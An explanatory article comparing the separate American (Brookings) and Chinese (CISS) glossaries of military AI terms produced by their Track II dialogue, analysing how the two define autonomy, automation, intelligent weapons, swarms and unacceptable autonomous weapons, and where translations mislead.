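# Shared US–Chinese Terminology and Glossaries for Military AI

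## The unofficial talks and their two parallel glossaries

Since August 2024, American and Chinese experts have published two parallel glossaries of the terms they use to discuss artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons, military command and national security. The American list appears on the website of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. The Chinese list comes from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Both came out of a series of unofficial talks that the two institutions began in October 2019. The lists share most of their headings, but each team wrote or chose its own definitions. Neither list is official or a translation of the other, and the two do not form an agreed bilingual dictionary.

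The talks began out of concern that the United States and China would misread each other. Chris Meserole, who helped to launch them while at Brookings, described their origins in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), a webinar with members of both teams. Around 2018, Meserole recalled, people in both capitals talked of an AI arms race, trust was low, and the two sides hardly discussed the subject with each other. Each might build up its forces in response to what it imagined the other was building, and the two could drift into a conflict that neither wanted. Meserole also had in mind the history of nuclear weapons, where useful norms had started between two powers and later spread to others.

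### Official, semi-official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify such talks by who takes part. In Track 1 talks, officials speak for their governments. American and Chinese officials held one on AI in Geneva in May 2024, which DefenseScoop (2024) described as the first product of an agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi. In Track II (or Track 2) talks, the participants are scholars, other experts, and often former officials or officers, none of whom speak for a government. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and outside experts. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reported such a meeting in Beijing in August 2026. Chinese government agencies and think tanks took part on one side, and the participants on the other included the Asia Society, an American non-profit.

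Track II talks are useful because the participants have no official authority, but this also makes them weak. R. David Edelman, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and former US official who sits on the American team, explained the appeal in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Experts can try out ideas while both governments keep "total deniability", and officials can later adopt some of those ideas or walk away. Officials also seldom have time for a hundred hours of discussion on one subject. But the participants cannot commit their governments to anything, so the definitions they write bind neither military.

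### Who sits on the two teams

In July 2019 Tsinghua's World Peace Forum, a security conference, held a special session on AI. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, said in the webinar that people from Brookings then approached a former Chinese vice foreign minister about a dialogue on AI and national security. The first round took place in October. According to *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published by Brookings, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity, paid for the work, and the teams met in neutral countries. During the pandemic they met online.

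The two teams published nothing for the first few years. Each side circulated memos before a meeting, and Meserole thought the most useful were those explaining how the teams believed AI systems fail. The teams also worked through fictional crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designed many of these and took care that the text didn't reveal whether the country in trouble was China or the United States.

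Colin Kahl, who had been the Pentagon's under secretary for policy under Biden, came to lead the American delegation. According to CISS (2024), its other members at the tenth round, held in Bali in June 2024, included Edelman, Schneider, Ryan Hass of Brookings, Michael Sellitto of the AI company Anthropic, and Jackie Kerr of the US National Defense University. The American glossary has no named authors, and Brookings credits it only to the US experts in the dialogue.

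The Chinese glossary, CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), ends by naming the fourteen members of its working group. Zhu Qichao and Xie Haibin are professors at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese military. Xu Weidi and Zhang Ling are retired senior colonels who used to work at China's National Defense University. Li Qiang directs an institute of military law, and most of the rest are international relations scholars at Tsinghua and other universities. Neither Zhu nor Xie appears on the team list that CISS published four months earlier in its *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024). That list ended with a note that a few important members preferred to stay anonymous, so it is hard to know when the two joined.

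"Unofficial" describes the participants' role in the talks, and they may still have close ties to the state. Kerr and the two Chinese professors worked for defence institutions while they took part. The lists are therefore some evidence of how each military establishment talks, but they are not statements of policy.

### Why definitions became a project

Kahl told the webinar that the participants noticed early on that they had no shared definitions of key AI terms, which he called a "limiting factor" on how precisely each side could understand the other. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, had the same problem in a separate Track II channel. Vincent (2024) reported in *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* that Shanahan found the Chinese participants meant something different by lethal autonomous weapons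 and that the two sides were "talking past each other". They understood the difference only after both had put their views in print. Shanahan gave the example that an American may say "system" where a Chinese colleague uses a word that translates as "platform". Listeners may picture different things even if an interpreter translates both words correctly.

The Chinese team was also encouraged by a joint glossary of nuclear terms published in 2022. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty had produced it after about ten years of difficult discussion, and Xiao took this as proof that rivals could agree on terms even for the most sensitive weapons.

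### From one planned glossary to two lists

The two teams set up a Terminology Working Group at their seventh round, and it first met, by video, on 10 August 2023. In its notice of the second meeting, on 19 September, CISS (2023) recorded 25 entries that appeared in both sides' drafts and a plan to release a joint US–China glossary. By the interim report of April 2024 the Chinese had proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42. (CISS dates that count to February 2023, which is almost certainly a slip for 2024, since the working group had not yet met.)

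The joint glossary never appeared. At the ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, the teams took up their first six terms, including weapons systems, autonomy and automation, and human-machine interaction. In the *Laying the groundwork* commentary, Brookings explained that the teams chose to compare definitions already published by agencies of their two governments instead of looking for a lowest common denominator. Neither institution seems to have said outright why the plan changed, but the commentary suggests it was probably because wording both sides could sign would have been too vague to tell either side much about the other. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow in the working group, similarly said in the webinar that the group cared more about learning why the two sides define things differently than about reaching a consensus.

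The experts went through 23 terms in Bali. Both institutions published their glossaries on 30 August 2024. The Chinese list has 26 numbered entries in five groups: weapons, intelligent or autonomous platforms, intelligent or autonomous technologies, action and control, and the human-machine relationship. The American list uses the same five headings but does not number its entries.

The second instalment dealt with risk. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) reports that the twelfth round, in Munich on 13 and 14 February 2025, produced 20 candidate terms, and that each side then defined nine of them. Brookings added its nine to the American list on 15 March 2025, and CISS posted the Chinese set a week later. The American additions are catastrophic risk, existential risk, AI controllability, AI governability, intentional escalation, unintentional escalation,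 strategic stability, dual-use technology, and "out of control AI-powered military crisis".

A single term, loss of control, came next. The teams discussed it at the thirteenth round, in Dubai in November 2025, and both institutions published their texts on 20 January 2026. The two texts are very different kinds of document. The American entry is one sentence long. The Chinese counterpart, CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), is a bilingual paper by Li Qiang alone, dated 28 December 2025. It contains an overview, a definition, a set of countermeasures and two tests from international law that Li offers as analogies.

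The fourteenth round met in Munich on 11 and 12 February 2026, with more than 40 people attending, according to CISS (2026). They were still clarifying the terminology of loss of control three weeks after publishing on it. There seems to be no public record of a later round. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, still counted 14 rounds in June.

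Since then, the new steps have come from the governments. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open an official dialogue on AI. In September, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported exchanges between official teams during trade consultations. The Washington summit later that month ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, although US officials had just announced plans for a line for the two sides to report AI incidents. By November, Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) had announced a public discussion of how the dialogue and the reporting line were progressing.

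Participants have sometimes described the glossaries as more unified than they are. At the webinar Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation supports the dialogue, praised the publication of "a common glossary", and Xiao spoke of reaching consensus on a joint one. The CISS team was more exact in its introduction to the Chinese edition of the June 2026 report, *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026) by Xiao, Sun and colleagues, where it wrote that the two sides had *each separately* (各自) issued three terminology reports. A reader has to compare two documents to see what "autonomy" means to both sides.

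### How the experts make an entry

The American experts mostly quote their own government. Their 48 footnotes cite the Defense Department's dictionary of military terms, Directive 3000.09 (the department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems), its 2022 strategy for responsible AI, joint doctrine on command and targeting, and papers from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency. Where official wording was missing or unsuitable, they turned to think tanks and UN researchers. The entry on meaningful human control quotes two American scholars, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. For the thresholds that define catastrophic and existential risk, they cite *How Much Is Enough?*, a book about Pentagon planning in the 1960s. The entries on AI controllability, loss of control and strategic stability have no footnotes, so the experts presumably wrote those definitions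 themselves.

Some of the official material is old. The definition of unmanned systems comes from a 2004 standards paper and the definition of an unmanned platform from the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, although the entry on autonomous weapons quotes the 2023 version. In the introduction to the list, Brookings (2024) warns that "in no case are definitions offered as official or authoritative" and that official policy will override these interim definitions as technology and doctrine change.

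The Chinese experts used more varied sources. They took weapons terms from the Chinese military's 2011 dictionary, the *China Military Encyclopaedia* and a dictionary of defence economics. Technical terms such as machine learning and neural networks come largely from national standards and from white papers on AI standardization. For autonomous weapons, they reprinted passages from China's 2022 working paper for the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which is a negotiating position, instead of writing a definition. Intelligent weapons is a term with a long history in Chinese military writing, and according to their footnote, they compiled that entry themselves from twenty years of Chinese scholarship.

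The entries do not all carry the same weight. Some have the backing of a ministry, a general staff or a standards body, while others are the considered opinion of fourteen people, or of one. This is harder to see in the English version of the Chinese list, which has no footnotes in the group of terms on the human-machine relationship. The Chinese original, CISS's *人工智能术语研究阶段性成果* (2024), does have footnotes there, and they show that the entry on controllability draws on two foreign ministry position papers, one from 2021 on military uses of AI and one from 2022 on AI ethics. The Chinese report has no disclaimer like the one in the American report, but its title describes its findings as interim.

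Three of the shared headings probably began in English, and the Chinese experts then had to decide what to write under them. For "chain of command" and "decision point," they explained the nearest concept in Chinese military usage. They introduced "meaningful human control" as a scholars' phrase with no official standing.

### Other channels

*When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network of such dialogues at think tanks and universities beyond Brookings and CISS. Shanahan's channel, which met in Thailand in May 2024, came closest to the glossary work. When Shanahan joined, around 2020, its participants were drafting mutual definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, but no such definitions have turned up in public. CISS also runs a Track II dialogue with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another Washington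 think tank. According to CISS (2025), its April 2025 session covered US–Chinese cooperation and competition in AI and the spread of the technology to developing countries. Neither that channel nor the official talks appear to have published a glossary, so for now the Brookings and CISS lists are the only published pair.

### Six Chinese words

A few Chinese words recur throughout the Chinese list, usually inside longer compounds.

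| Chinese | Pronunciation | Usual English | Example from the Chinese texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 自主 | zìzhǔ | autonomous, autonomy | 自主武器系统, autonomous weapon systems |
| 自动 | zìdòng | automatic, automated | 自动控制, automatic control |
| 智能 | zhìnéng | intelligent, intelligence | 智能武器, intelligent weapons |
| 无人 | wúrén | unmanned (literally "no person") | 无人系统, unmanned systems |
| 控制 | kòngzhì | control | 指挥控制, command and control |
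| 失控 | shīkòng | loss of control, out of control | 失控, the subject of Li's paper |

智能 is also the second half of 人工智能, the Chinese for artificial intelligence, so "intelligent weapon" and "AI weapon" are closer in Chinese than in English. 自主 and 自动 both begin with 自, "self", but 主 has the sense of a master or owner, while 动 means to move.

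## Autonomy, automation and intelligent weapons

Both teams list 自主 and 自动 together under the heading "autonomous control". The two words differ in roughly the same way as "autonomy" and "automation" do in English. But the definitions under the heading use different tests, which sometimes give different results.

The American list from Brookings defines autonomy as a system's ability to reach goals independently, or with minimal human supervision, in surroundings that are "complex and unpredictable". The experts took that wording from the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for responsible AI. Their definition of automation, which has no footnote, describes it as "very similar to autonomy". An automated system also runs with little or no supervision, but its task is narrower or more constrained. An autonomous system can be made up of automated subsystems. In the experts' example, an aircraft may be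 able to find its own way through difficult physical and military environments, while its automated subsystems follow a route, avoid obstacles and keep the aircraft stable.

The Chinese list from CISS defines autonomous control as the ability to combine sensing, decision-making, cooperation and action without human intervention. Such a system makes its own decisions in an "unstructured environment" and continues until it reaches a goal that people set beforehand. In automatic control, by contrast, a machine or one variable in a production process follows a predetermined pattern without anyone taking part directly.

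The American and Chinese distinctions nearly match, because people can usually write out the steps of a narrow task in advance and usually can't for a broad task in confusing surroundings. The American experts base their distinction on how broad the task is, while the Chinese experts base theirs on whether the machine works out the steps for itself. The two distinctions give different results when the task is narrow and the surroundings are messy.

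The lists also differ slightly on the human role. Under the American definition, which allows minimal supervision, a drone is still autonomous if someone watches it and occasionally corrects it. The Chinese definition, read strictly, allows no human intervention. The Chinese experts probably did not mean it that strictly, since their entry on autonomous weapons refers to "different degrees" of autonomous capability. The American heading includes "semi-autonomous, fully autonomous" in brackets, but the entry defines neither term.

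The English edition of the Chinese list makes the distinction between automatic and autonomous look less clear than it is. It describes automatic control as "an autonomous operation of machines", which would make automation a kind of autonomy. The Chinese edition from CISS uses 自动地, "automatically", there, so the translation introduced the confusion. In the English edition, autonomous systems also "accomplish predetermined targets". The Chinese word, 目标, can mean either a goal or a target, and the same list uses it in the entry on identifying targets. In the entry on control it plainly means a goal, but an American reading the English text in a weapons glossary could easily take "predetermined targets" to mean a list of things to strike.

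The Chinese definitions blur autonomy and automation in one place. The entry on autonomous control also defines an "autonomous control *system*", in wording the experts took from a military dictionary of 2000. Such a system uses computers, actuators and feedback to stabilise, regulate, optimise and adapt itself. An ordinary autopilot does at least the first two, and the American experts count keeping an aircraft stable as automation.

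### A missile, an obstacle and a search

A cruise missile that follows a route loaded before launch, and steers back when wind pushes it sideways, is automated under both the American and Chinese definitions. The American experts list route-following as an automated task, and under the Chinese definitions the missile follows a predetermined pattern. The missile is not autonomous by an older engineering test either, because its designers anticipated wind. In *Autonomous Systems*, an article from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Watson and Scheidt (2005) reserve "autonomous" for systems that can change their behaviour in response to unanticipated events.

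Missiles that nobody steers after launch are easily mistaken for autonomous ones. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, quotes a designer at CASIC, a Chinese state missile maker, who said in 2016 that China's future cruise missiles would have "a very high level of AI and autonomy". Commanders would be able to control them in real time, fire and forget them, or give them more tasks in flight. Only fire-and-forget removes human control after launch, and a pre-programmed missile can already do that. The designer may well have had more in mind, but none of these abilities requires autonomy as either glossary defines it.

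A drone that avoids obstacles is harder to classify. The American experts describe obstacle avoidance as the work of an automated subsystem, but under the Chinese definitions it depends on how the drone does it. If the drone stops whenever a sensor detects something within five metres, that is automatic control, because its designers specified the reaction. If it maps a forest as it flies and keeps recalculating a path between the trees, it senses, decides and acts in an unstructured environment with no human help. Apart from the cooperation, that is almost exactly how the Chinese experts define autonomous control. Watson and Scheidt's test doesn't settle the case either, because the designers expected trees but not this particular tree, which could be called anticipated or unanticipated. A Chinese engineer could therefore truthfully report autonomous obstacle avoidance in a drone that an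 American colleague would describe as a piloted aircraft with an automated safety feature.

A drone that chooses its own search pattern is autonomous in both lists. For example, an operator tells it to find a ship in a stretch of sea, and the drone decides where to fly and changes its plan as the weather shifts. If it only picks one of three stored patterns according to the size of the area, both teams would probably call it automated. These labels apply whether or not the drone is armed. Choosing where to search is different from choosing what to attack, which is what matters in US policy on autonomous weapons.

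A yes-or-no label doesn't describe cases like the drone in the forest well, and engineers in both countries often use a scale instead. In 2002 the US Air Force Research Laboratory defined ten levels of autonomous control for drones, from remote piloting at level 1 to full autonomy at level 10, and Chinese drone engineers use the same levels. Neither glossary mentions the scale. An American and a Chinese expert would probably misunderstand each other less if they said "level 6" than if they said "autonomous".

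### What else 自主 can mean

In everyday and political Chinese, 自主 describes anyone or anything that makes its own decisions, and it is used as often for a company or a country as for a machine.

| Chinese phrase | Usual English | Who or what is 自主 |
|---|---|---|
| 自主武器系统 | autonomous weapon systems | the weapon |
| 自主智能体 | autonomous agent (an AI system that acts for itself) | the software |
| 自主研发 | independently developed | the developer |
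| 自主创新 | indigenous or independent innovation | the country's science and industry |
| 自主可控 | independent and controllable | the country's supply of technology |

The translation of the fourth phrase is disputed. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2022), part of a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, sets out the case for both "independent" and "indigenous". "Independent" fits Xi Jinping's aim of ending reliance on foreign technology. "Indigenous" sounds milder and fits an older, more ordinary ambition to make more valuable goods at home. Official Chinese military media lean towards the "independent" sense. DigiChina thought there might be no definitive answer. The choice affects how threatening the policy looks to a foreign reader.

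The phrase 自主可控 can mislead people who work on military AI. According to MERICS, a China research institute in Berlin, Xi used it at a Politburo meeting on AI in April 2025, when he called for a domestic ecosystem of hardware and software. He was talking about reliance on foreign suppliers, but a word-for-word translation, "autonomous and controllable AI", would sound like a promise about safe machines. The confusion is easier because 可控 is also the root of 可控性, the Chinese list's word for human control over AI. At the same meeting, as quoted in DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025), Xi also asked for AI that is "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable", and there "controllable" does refer to the technology's behaviour.

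The same misreading can occur in writing about weapons. Kania cites a 2016 headline from the state news agency Xinhua that describes the Sea Wing, an underwater glider, as 自主研发 (independently developed) by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Because the glider has no crew, a hurried reader might take 自主 to describe how it steers.

There seems to be no recorded case of an analyst confusing the two senses of 自主, "autonomous" and "domestically controlled", in print and drawing a wrong conclusion about a weapon. Fluent readers will rarely confuse them, because the next word normally settles the sense. Keyword searches are more likely to mix them up. Anyone who counted 自主 in Chinese defence documents to measure interest in autonomous weapons would also count claims of domestic manufacture.

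Chinese writers also have more than one word for the autonomy of machines. The Chinese heading on underwater vehicles gives both 自主 and 自治, the word used in the names of China's autonomous regions, but the English edition omits both. The entry says these vehicles perform their tasks 自动 ("automatically"), while surface vessels have "autonomous navigation". The experts probably distinguished 自主 from 自动 in their definitions and used the words loosely elsewhere, as most people do in English, rather than meaning that surface vessels are more intelligent.

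### Intelligent weapons and "intelligentization"

The two lists have much less in common under "intelligent weapons". The Chinese experts define an intelligent weapon (智能武器) as a weapon, a weapon system or related military equipment with some degree of autonomous decision-making, target recognition, tracking and attack. AI, sensors and automation systems supply these abilities, which make the weapon more efficient and accurate and less dependent on human operators. The definition sets no minimum degree of autonomy, so it could cover a heat-seeking missile, which has a sensor and tracks its target. The Chinese wording also ends the list of technologies with 等 ("and so on"), so it's not certain that an intelligent weapon must use AI.

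The entry then states that humans are the main actors in military affairs, so they should keep the necessary ability to intervene when an intelligent weapon reaches a relatively high level of autonomy. This is a rule rather than part of the definition, so a weapon that nobody could stop would still count as an intelligent weapon but would break the rule. The rule does not cover weapons with little autonomy, presumably because people are already operating them.

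The American experts had no equivalent. Under this heading, they gave a definition of "intelligence in unmanned systems" from *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008), a vocabulary for robots and drones published by NIST, the US standards agency. By this definition, an unmanned system is intelligent if it has "contextual autonomous capability" and can exercise it. According to the experts' footnote, this capability has three dimensions: the complexity of the system's missions, the complexity of its environment, and its independence from people. A robot that inspects collapsed buildings under close remote control might score high on environmental complexity but low on independence.

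This definition doesn't mention weapons, so a warehouse robot could meet it. It also probably leaves out some of the weapons that a Chinese officer would think of first. According to the American list, missiles, rockets and artillery "are not considered unmanned systems", although a footnote notes that the Pentagon's own dictionary calls a guided missile an unmanned vehicle. A cruise missile with an AI seeker is clearly an intelligent weapon in the Chinese sense, but the American definition under the same heading, read with the list's other entries, doesn't cover it.

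Both teams explain intelligence in terms of autonomy, so their explanations don't make clear what "intelligent" adds to "autonomous".

Chinese experts had more reason to define the term because it belongs to a larger idea. The suffix 化 works like "-ization", and 智能化, "intelligentization", is the process of making something intelligent. Chinese military writers list it with mechanisation and informatisation (building forces around information networks). Xi called for faster "military intelligentization" (军事智能化) in his address to the Communist Party congress in 2017. The official English version of China's 2019 defence white paper uses "the development of an intelligent military", though Kania notes that "intelligentization" is the more literal translation. The white paper's phrase loses the sense of a programme covering a whole force.

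*China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, 2026) describes the use of AI in logistics, training, intelligence processing, command and advice to national leaders, as well as in weapons. Qi Haotian teaches at Peking University and belongs to the group that wrote the Chinese glossary. Robots that fire on their own are only a small part of what "intelligentized warfare" covers. Chinese writers also apply the term to foreign militaries. A 2021 CISS report uses 军事智能化 ("military intelligentization") for the efforts of the United States, Russia, France, Israel and South Korea.

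Kania found that Chinese military scientists wrote more often of "AI weapons" or "intelligentized weapons" (智能化武器) than of "autonomous weapons", a term more common when Chinese authors discussed the international debate over a ban. Kania thought the difference subtle but possibly significant, because it emphasizes a weapon's intelligence in selecting and engaging targets. A foreign analyst who searched only for the Chinese equivalent of "autonomous weapon" would therefore find many texts on diplomacy but miss much of the writing on engineering.

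The Chinese military's 2011 dictionary had already defined an "AI weapon" (人工智能武器) as one that uses AI to automatically pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets. Kania's translation of the entry mentions no human role. The 2024 glossary added the sentence about human intervention, but this is the experts' own wording and does not reflect a change in military doctrine.

### "AI-enabled weapon", a phrase without an entry

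Qi proposes that China and the United States jointly support the simple principle that armed forces should use "AI-enabled weapons and military systems" only under certain conditions and in certain ways. Qi concedes that the principle might lack operational benchmarks. It would also lack an agreed definition of the weapons it covers, because neither the American list nor the first Chinese list has an entry for "AI-enabled weapon".

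Both teams still use similar phrases. The American experts quote a Pentagon reference to "AI-enabled autonomous systems" and write of an "AI-powered military asset" in their definition of an out-of-control crisis. The Chinese list uses "AI-enabled" in its entry on meaningful human control, which covers "autonomous weapon systems or lethal AI-enabled weapon systems". The "or" suggests two different groups. The Chinese term for "AI-enabled" here is AI赋能, literally "given ability by AI", but by the end of the same sentence the entry has dropped 赋能 and refers to "lethal AI weapon systems". If "AI weapon" has its 2011 dictionary meaning, it is a weapon that finds and destroys targets by itself, whereas an "AI-enabled weapon" is any weapon that AI helps in some way.

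The AI lexicon published by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office has no entry for autonomy, automation or AI-enabled weapons. It defines an AI system as anything, from software to hardware, that operates "in whole or in part" using AI. By analogy, an AI-enabled weapon would be a weapon in which AI performs some function, whether or not the weapon selects its own targets. That is also the most natural reading of the English phrase. The three most common uses of AI in and around weapons give an idea of this reading's limits.

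Target recognition shows most clearly how an AI-enabled weapon differs from an autonomous one. If software labels a shape in a camera image as a tank and a gunner decides whether to fire, the weapon is AI-enabled but not autonomous. It becomes autonomous as well if the label alone triggers the shot. The recognition software may be identical in both weapons, in which case an inspector could not tell them apart by examining it.

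AI can also steer weapons, and Kania mentions Chinese research on neural networks for guiding hypersonic glide vehicles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Such a vehicle might adapt its flight in ways that satisfy either glossary's definition of autonomy while still heading for a target that a commander chose before launch. It would then be an AI-enabled weapon that moves autonomously, but not an autonomous weapon as US policy defines the term.

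It is unclear whether the term "AI weapon" covers decision-support software. In ordinary English, a program that sorts intelligence reports and recommends targets to a headquarters isn't a weapon. But the American list defines a weapons system as one or more weapons together with "all related equipment, materials, services, personnel", which could well include a targeting program. The Chinese definition of an intelligent weapon includes supporting military equipment, and the 2011 dictionary lists decision-assistance systems among the usual components of an AI weapon. A Chinese participant relying on that dictionary could assume that a rule on AI weapons covers the headquarters software, while an American assumed that it covers only weapons such as missiles.

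The term "AI-enabled" has no firm lower limit. The American list's definition of artificial intelligence gives recognising patterns as its first example of an AI task. As Kania points out, Chinese engineers worked on automatic target recognition well before the current worry about autonomous weapons, and so did engineers elsewhere. Whether an old missile that matches its sensor image against a stored one is AI-enabled depends on how broadly one defines AI.

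Some autonomous weapons are not AI-enabled. In *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, Antsaklis defines autonomy as the ability to achieve goals under uncertainty and deliberately leaves out the technical means. Kania also notes that autonomy doesn't require AI. For example, a munition could circle over an area and dive on any radar whose signal matches a stored pattern, without using machine learning. Under US policy it would be an autonomous weapon, since it selects and attacks a target with no further human input. Under the Chinese list's definitions, its behaviour might be only automatic control. A treaty that regulated only AI-enabled weapons might not cover this munition, and one that regulated only autonomous weapons would not cover the gunner's camera.

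### Swarms and clusters

The lists differ most in their entries on "intelligent cluster/swarm systems". The American experts used UN researchers' definition of a robotic swarm as a system of several robots that coordinate their actions to reach a common goal. They added Paul Scharre's definition of an "intelligent robotic swarm", in which uninhabited vehicles coordinate autonomously while people direct the mission as a whole.

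The Chinese experts' entry combines two definitions that differ on central control, and neither describes a group of drones. The first, from a 2022 national standard, defines an "artificial intelligence cluster" (人工智能集群) as a set of AI computing units under unified control. According to the notes, these units may be processors or servers, as in a data centre. The second, from a Tsinghua University Press book, defines "swarm intelligence" (群体智能) as the ability of many simple individuals to carry out a complex task by cooperating. The book says they can do this without centralised control.

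The trouble comes partly from the heading, which in the Chinese edition reads 集群智能/群体智能, "cluster intelligence / group intelligence". These terms name kinds of intelligence, and only the English edition turns them into "systems". The word 集群 also adds to the trouble because it can mean a cluster of servers or a formation of drones, much as an English-speaking engineer may use "cluster" for both computers and aircraft.

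Chinese specialists also know the military and robotic sense of 集群. In *UnIC*, an article on cooperating unmanned systems, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022) write of these systems' growing 集群 autonomy and call their own design an "unmanned intelligent cluster". Kania lists swarming among the fields in which the Chinese military was investing heavily. The experts behind the Chinese list probably took their definition from the national standard for AI terms because it was authoritative, even though it described computers. A reader of the American list would take a proposal to limit "intelligent clusters" to be about groups of drones, while a reader of the Chinese list could think it was about server racks.

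## What counts as an autonomous weapon

The American and Chinese entries for "autonomous weapons (systems)" cover the same weapons, whereas their entries for "intelligent cluster/swarm systems" cover different objects. The American entry gives a definition meant to settle whether a particular weapon is autonomous, while the Chinese entry gives a policy on which autonomous weapons states should ban.

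The American experts, writing for Brookings, copied their entry from the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes "operator-supervised" weapons, whose operators can override them, as long as the weapon doesn't need a person to pick the target or order the attack. The entry doesn't mention AI, learning or death, so a weapon that attacks only empty vehicles can also qualify.

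Read literally, the word "can" extends the definition to a weapon that is able to choose its own targets even while its crew keeps that mode switched off. The US military seems to apply the definition less strictly. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy, though they can now operate fully autonomously. In US policy, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

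The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) does not prohibit autonomous weapons, but it sets conditions on them. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the directive makes certain senior officials responsible for overseeing the development, purchase, testing and use of such weapons, with some exceptions. A former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive under Biden wrote in War on the Rocks that advocacy groups seemed to think the department was hoarding killer robots, while many people inside it believed the original 2012 text prohibited them. The directive does not apply to mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator guides by hand. A landmine explodes under whoever steps on it, with no operator present to select the target, so without that exclusion it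 might well count as an autonomous weapon.

The Chinese entry reprints part of China's 2022 working paper for the UN talks held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It has no one-sentence definition and no select-and-engage test. It first describes the purpose of autonomy as making a weapon less dependent on people and outside resources and better able to adapt and survive in battle. It then divides the "killing chain" (杀伤链) into observation, judgment, decision and action. It ends with a proposal to sort autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which would be prohibited, and "acceptable" ones, which would be regulated. The experts placed the paper's criteria for these categories four entries earlier in the CISS list, under "weapons system".

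### China's five marks of an unacceptable weapon

The working paper gives five basic characteristics of an unacceptable weapon. The English edition translates four of them fairly closely.

| Chinese | Literal meaning | English edition | Explanation in the Chinese text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 致命性 | lethality | Lethality | It has a payload and means sufficient to kill. |
| 全自主性 | full autonomy | Full autonomy | No person intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its mission. |
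| 无法终止性 | impossibility of termination | Irreversibility | Once it starts, there is no means of ending its operation. |
| 滥杀性 | indiscriminate killing | Indiscriminate killing | It automatically carries out killing tasks whatever the conditions, occasion or target. |
| 进化性 | evolution | Evolution | It learns by itself from its environment and gains functions and abilities beyond what people predicted. |

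An "acceptable" weapon has a relatively high degree of autonomy but should always remain under human control. People can use it safely, credibly, reliably and controllably, and can suspend it at any time. In military operations, it should be able to comply with the basic principles of international humanitarian law, including distinction (attacking only military targets), proportionality (not causing excessive civilian harm) and precaution.

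How much the paper would ban depends on whether a weapon needs all five characteristics to be unacceptable. In the Chinese text, an unacceptable weapon "should satisfy but not be limited to" (应满足但不限于) the five. "Should satisfy" most naturally means that it must have all of them. One alone can't be enough, because every autonomous weapon able to kill would then be unacceptable, and there would be little point in requiring acceptable ones to comply with the law of war. "Not limited to" is harder to interpret. It may let states add more characteristics, which would make the banned class even smaller if a weapon needed every one, or it may mean that a weapon could be unacceptable for some other reason.

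### Irreversibility, intervention and suspension

"Irreversibility" is a poor translation of 无法终止性, which is about whether anyone can end the machine's operation. In English, an irreversible act is one whose effects nobody can undo, and in that sense every weapon that kills is irreversible. The explanation after the heading, "No means to terminate once activated", makes the intended meaning clear to a careful reader. But the next entry in the English edition uses "reversibility" for the effects of non-lethal weapons, which are supposed to wear off. Readers who see only the heading, or a list of the five marks in someone else's summary, will probably think the mark refers to lasting damage.

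A less visible problem is that the Chinese and English editions define the acceptable class differently. The Chinese edition from CISS requires that people "can suspend its operation at any time" (人类可随时中止其运行), while the English edition requires only that the weapon "allow human intervention at any time". Intervention could be much less than suspension. For example, an operator might be able to move a munition's search area a few kilometres by radio but not call off the attack. That munition could meet the English condition but would fail the Chinese one. The experts distinguish these terms elsewhere, since their entry on controllability lists intervening, suspending and terminating separately (干预、中止或终止).

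The Chinese words for "suspend" (中止) and "terminate" (终止) are also pronounced identically, *zhōngzhǐ*. In the working paper, nobody can terminate (终止) an unacceptable weapon, but people can suspend (中止) an acceptable one. An interpreter would have to guess from context whether a Chinese speaker meant that somebody could pause an attack or end it for good.

"Full autonomy" is an accurate translation of 全自主性, but it can mislead. Americans often use "fully autonomous weapon" for one that selects and attacks targets by itself. The phrase came up in the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic in early 2026, which Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes. Anthropic had refused to drop safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In the Chinese paper, 全自主性 applies only if no person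 can intervene or exercise control during the entire mission. A weapon that picks its own target while an officer watches and can stop it is fully autonomous in the loose American sense but not in the Chinese one.

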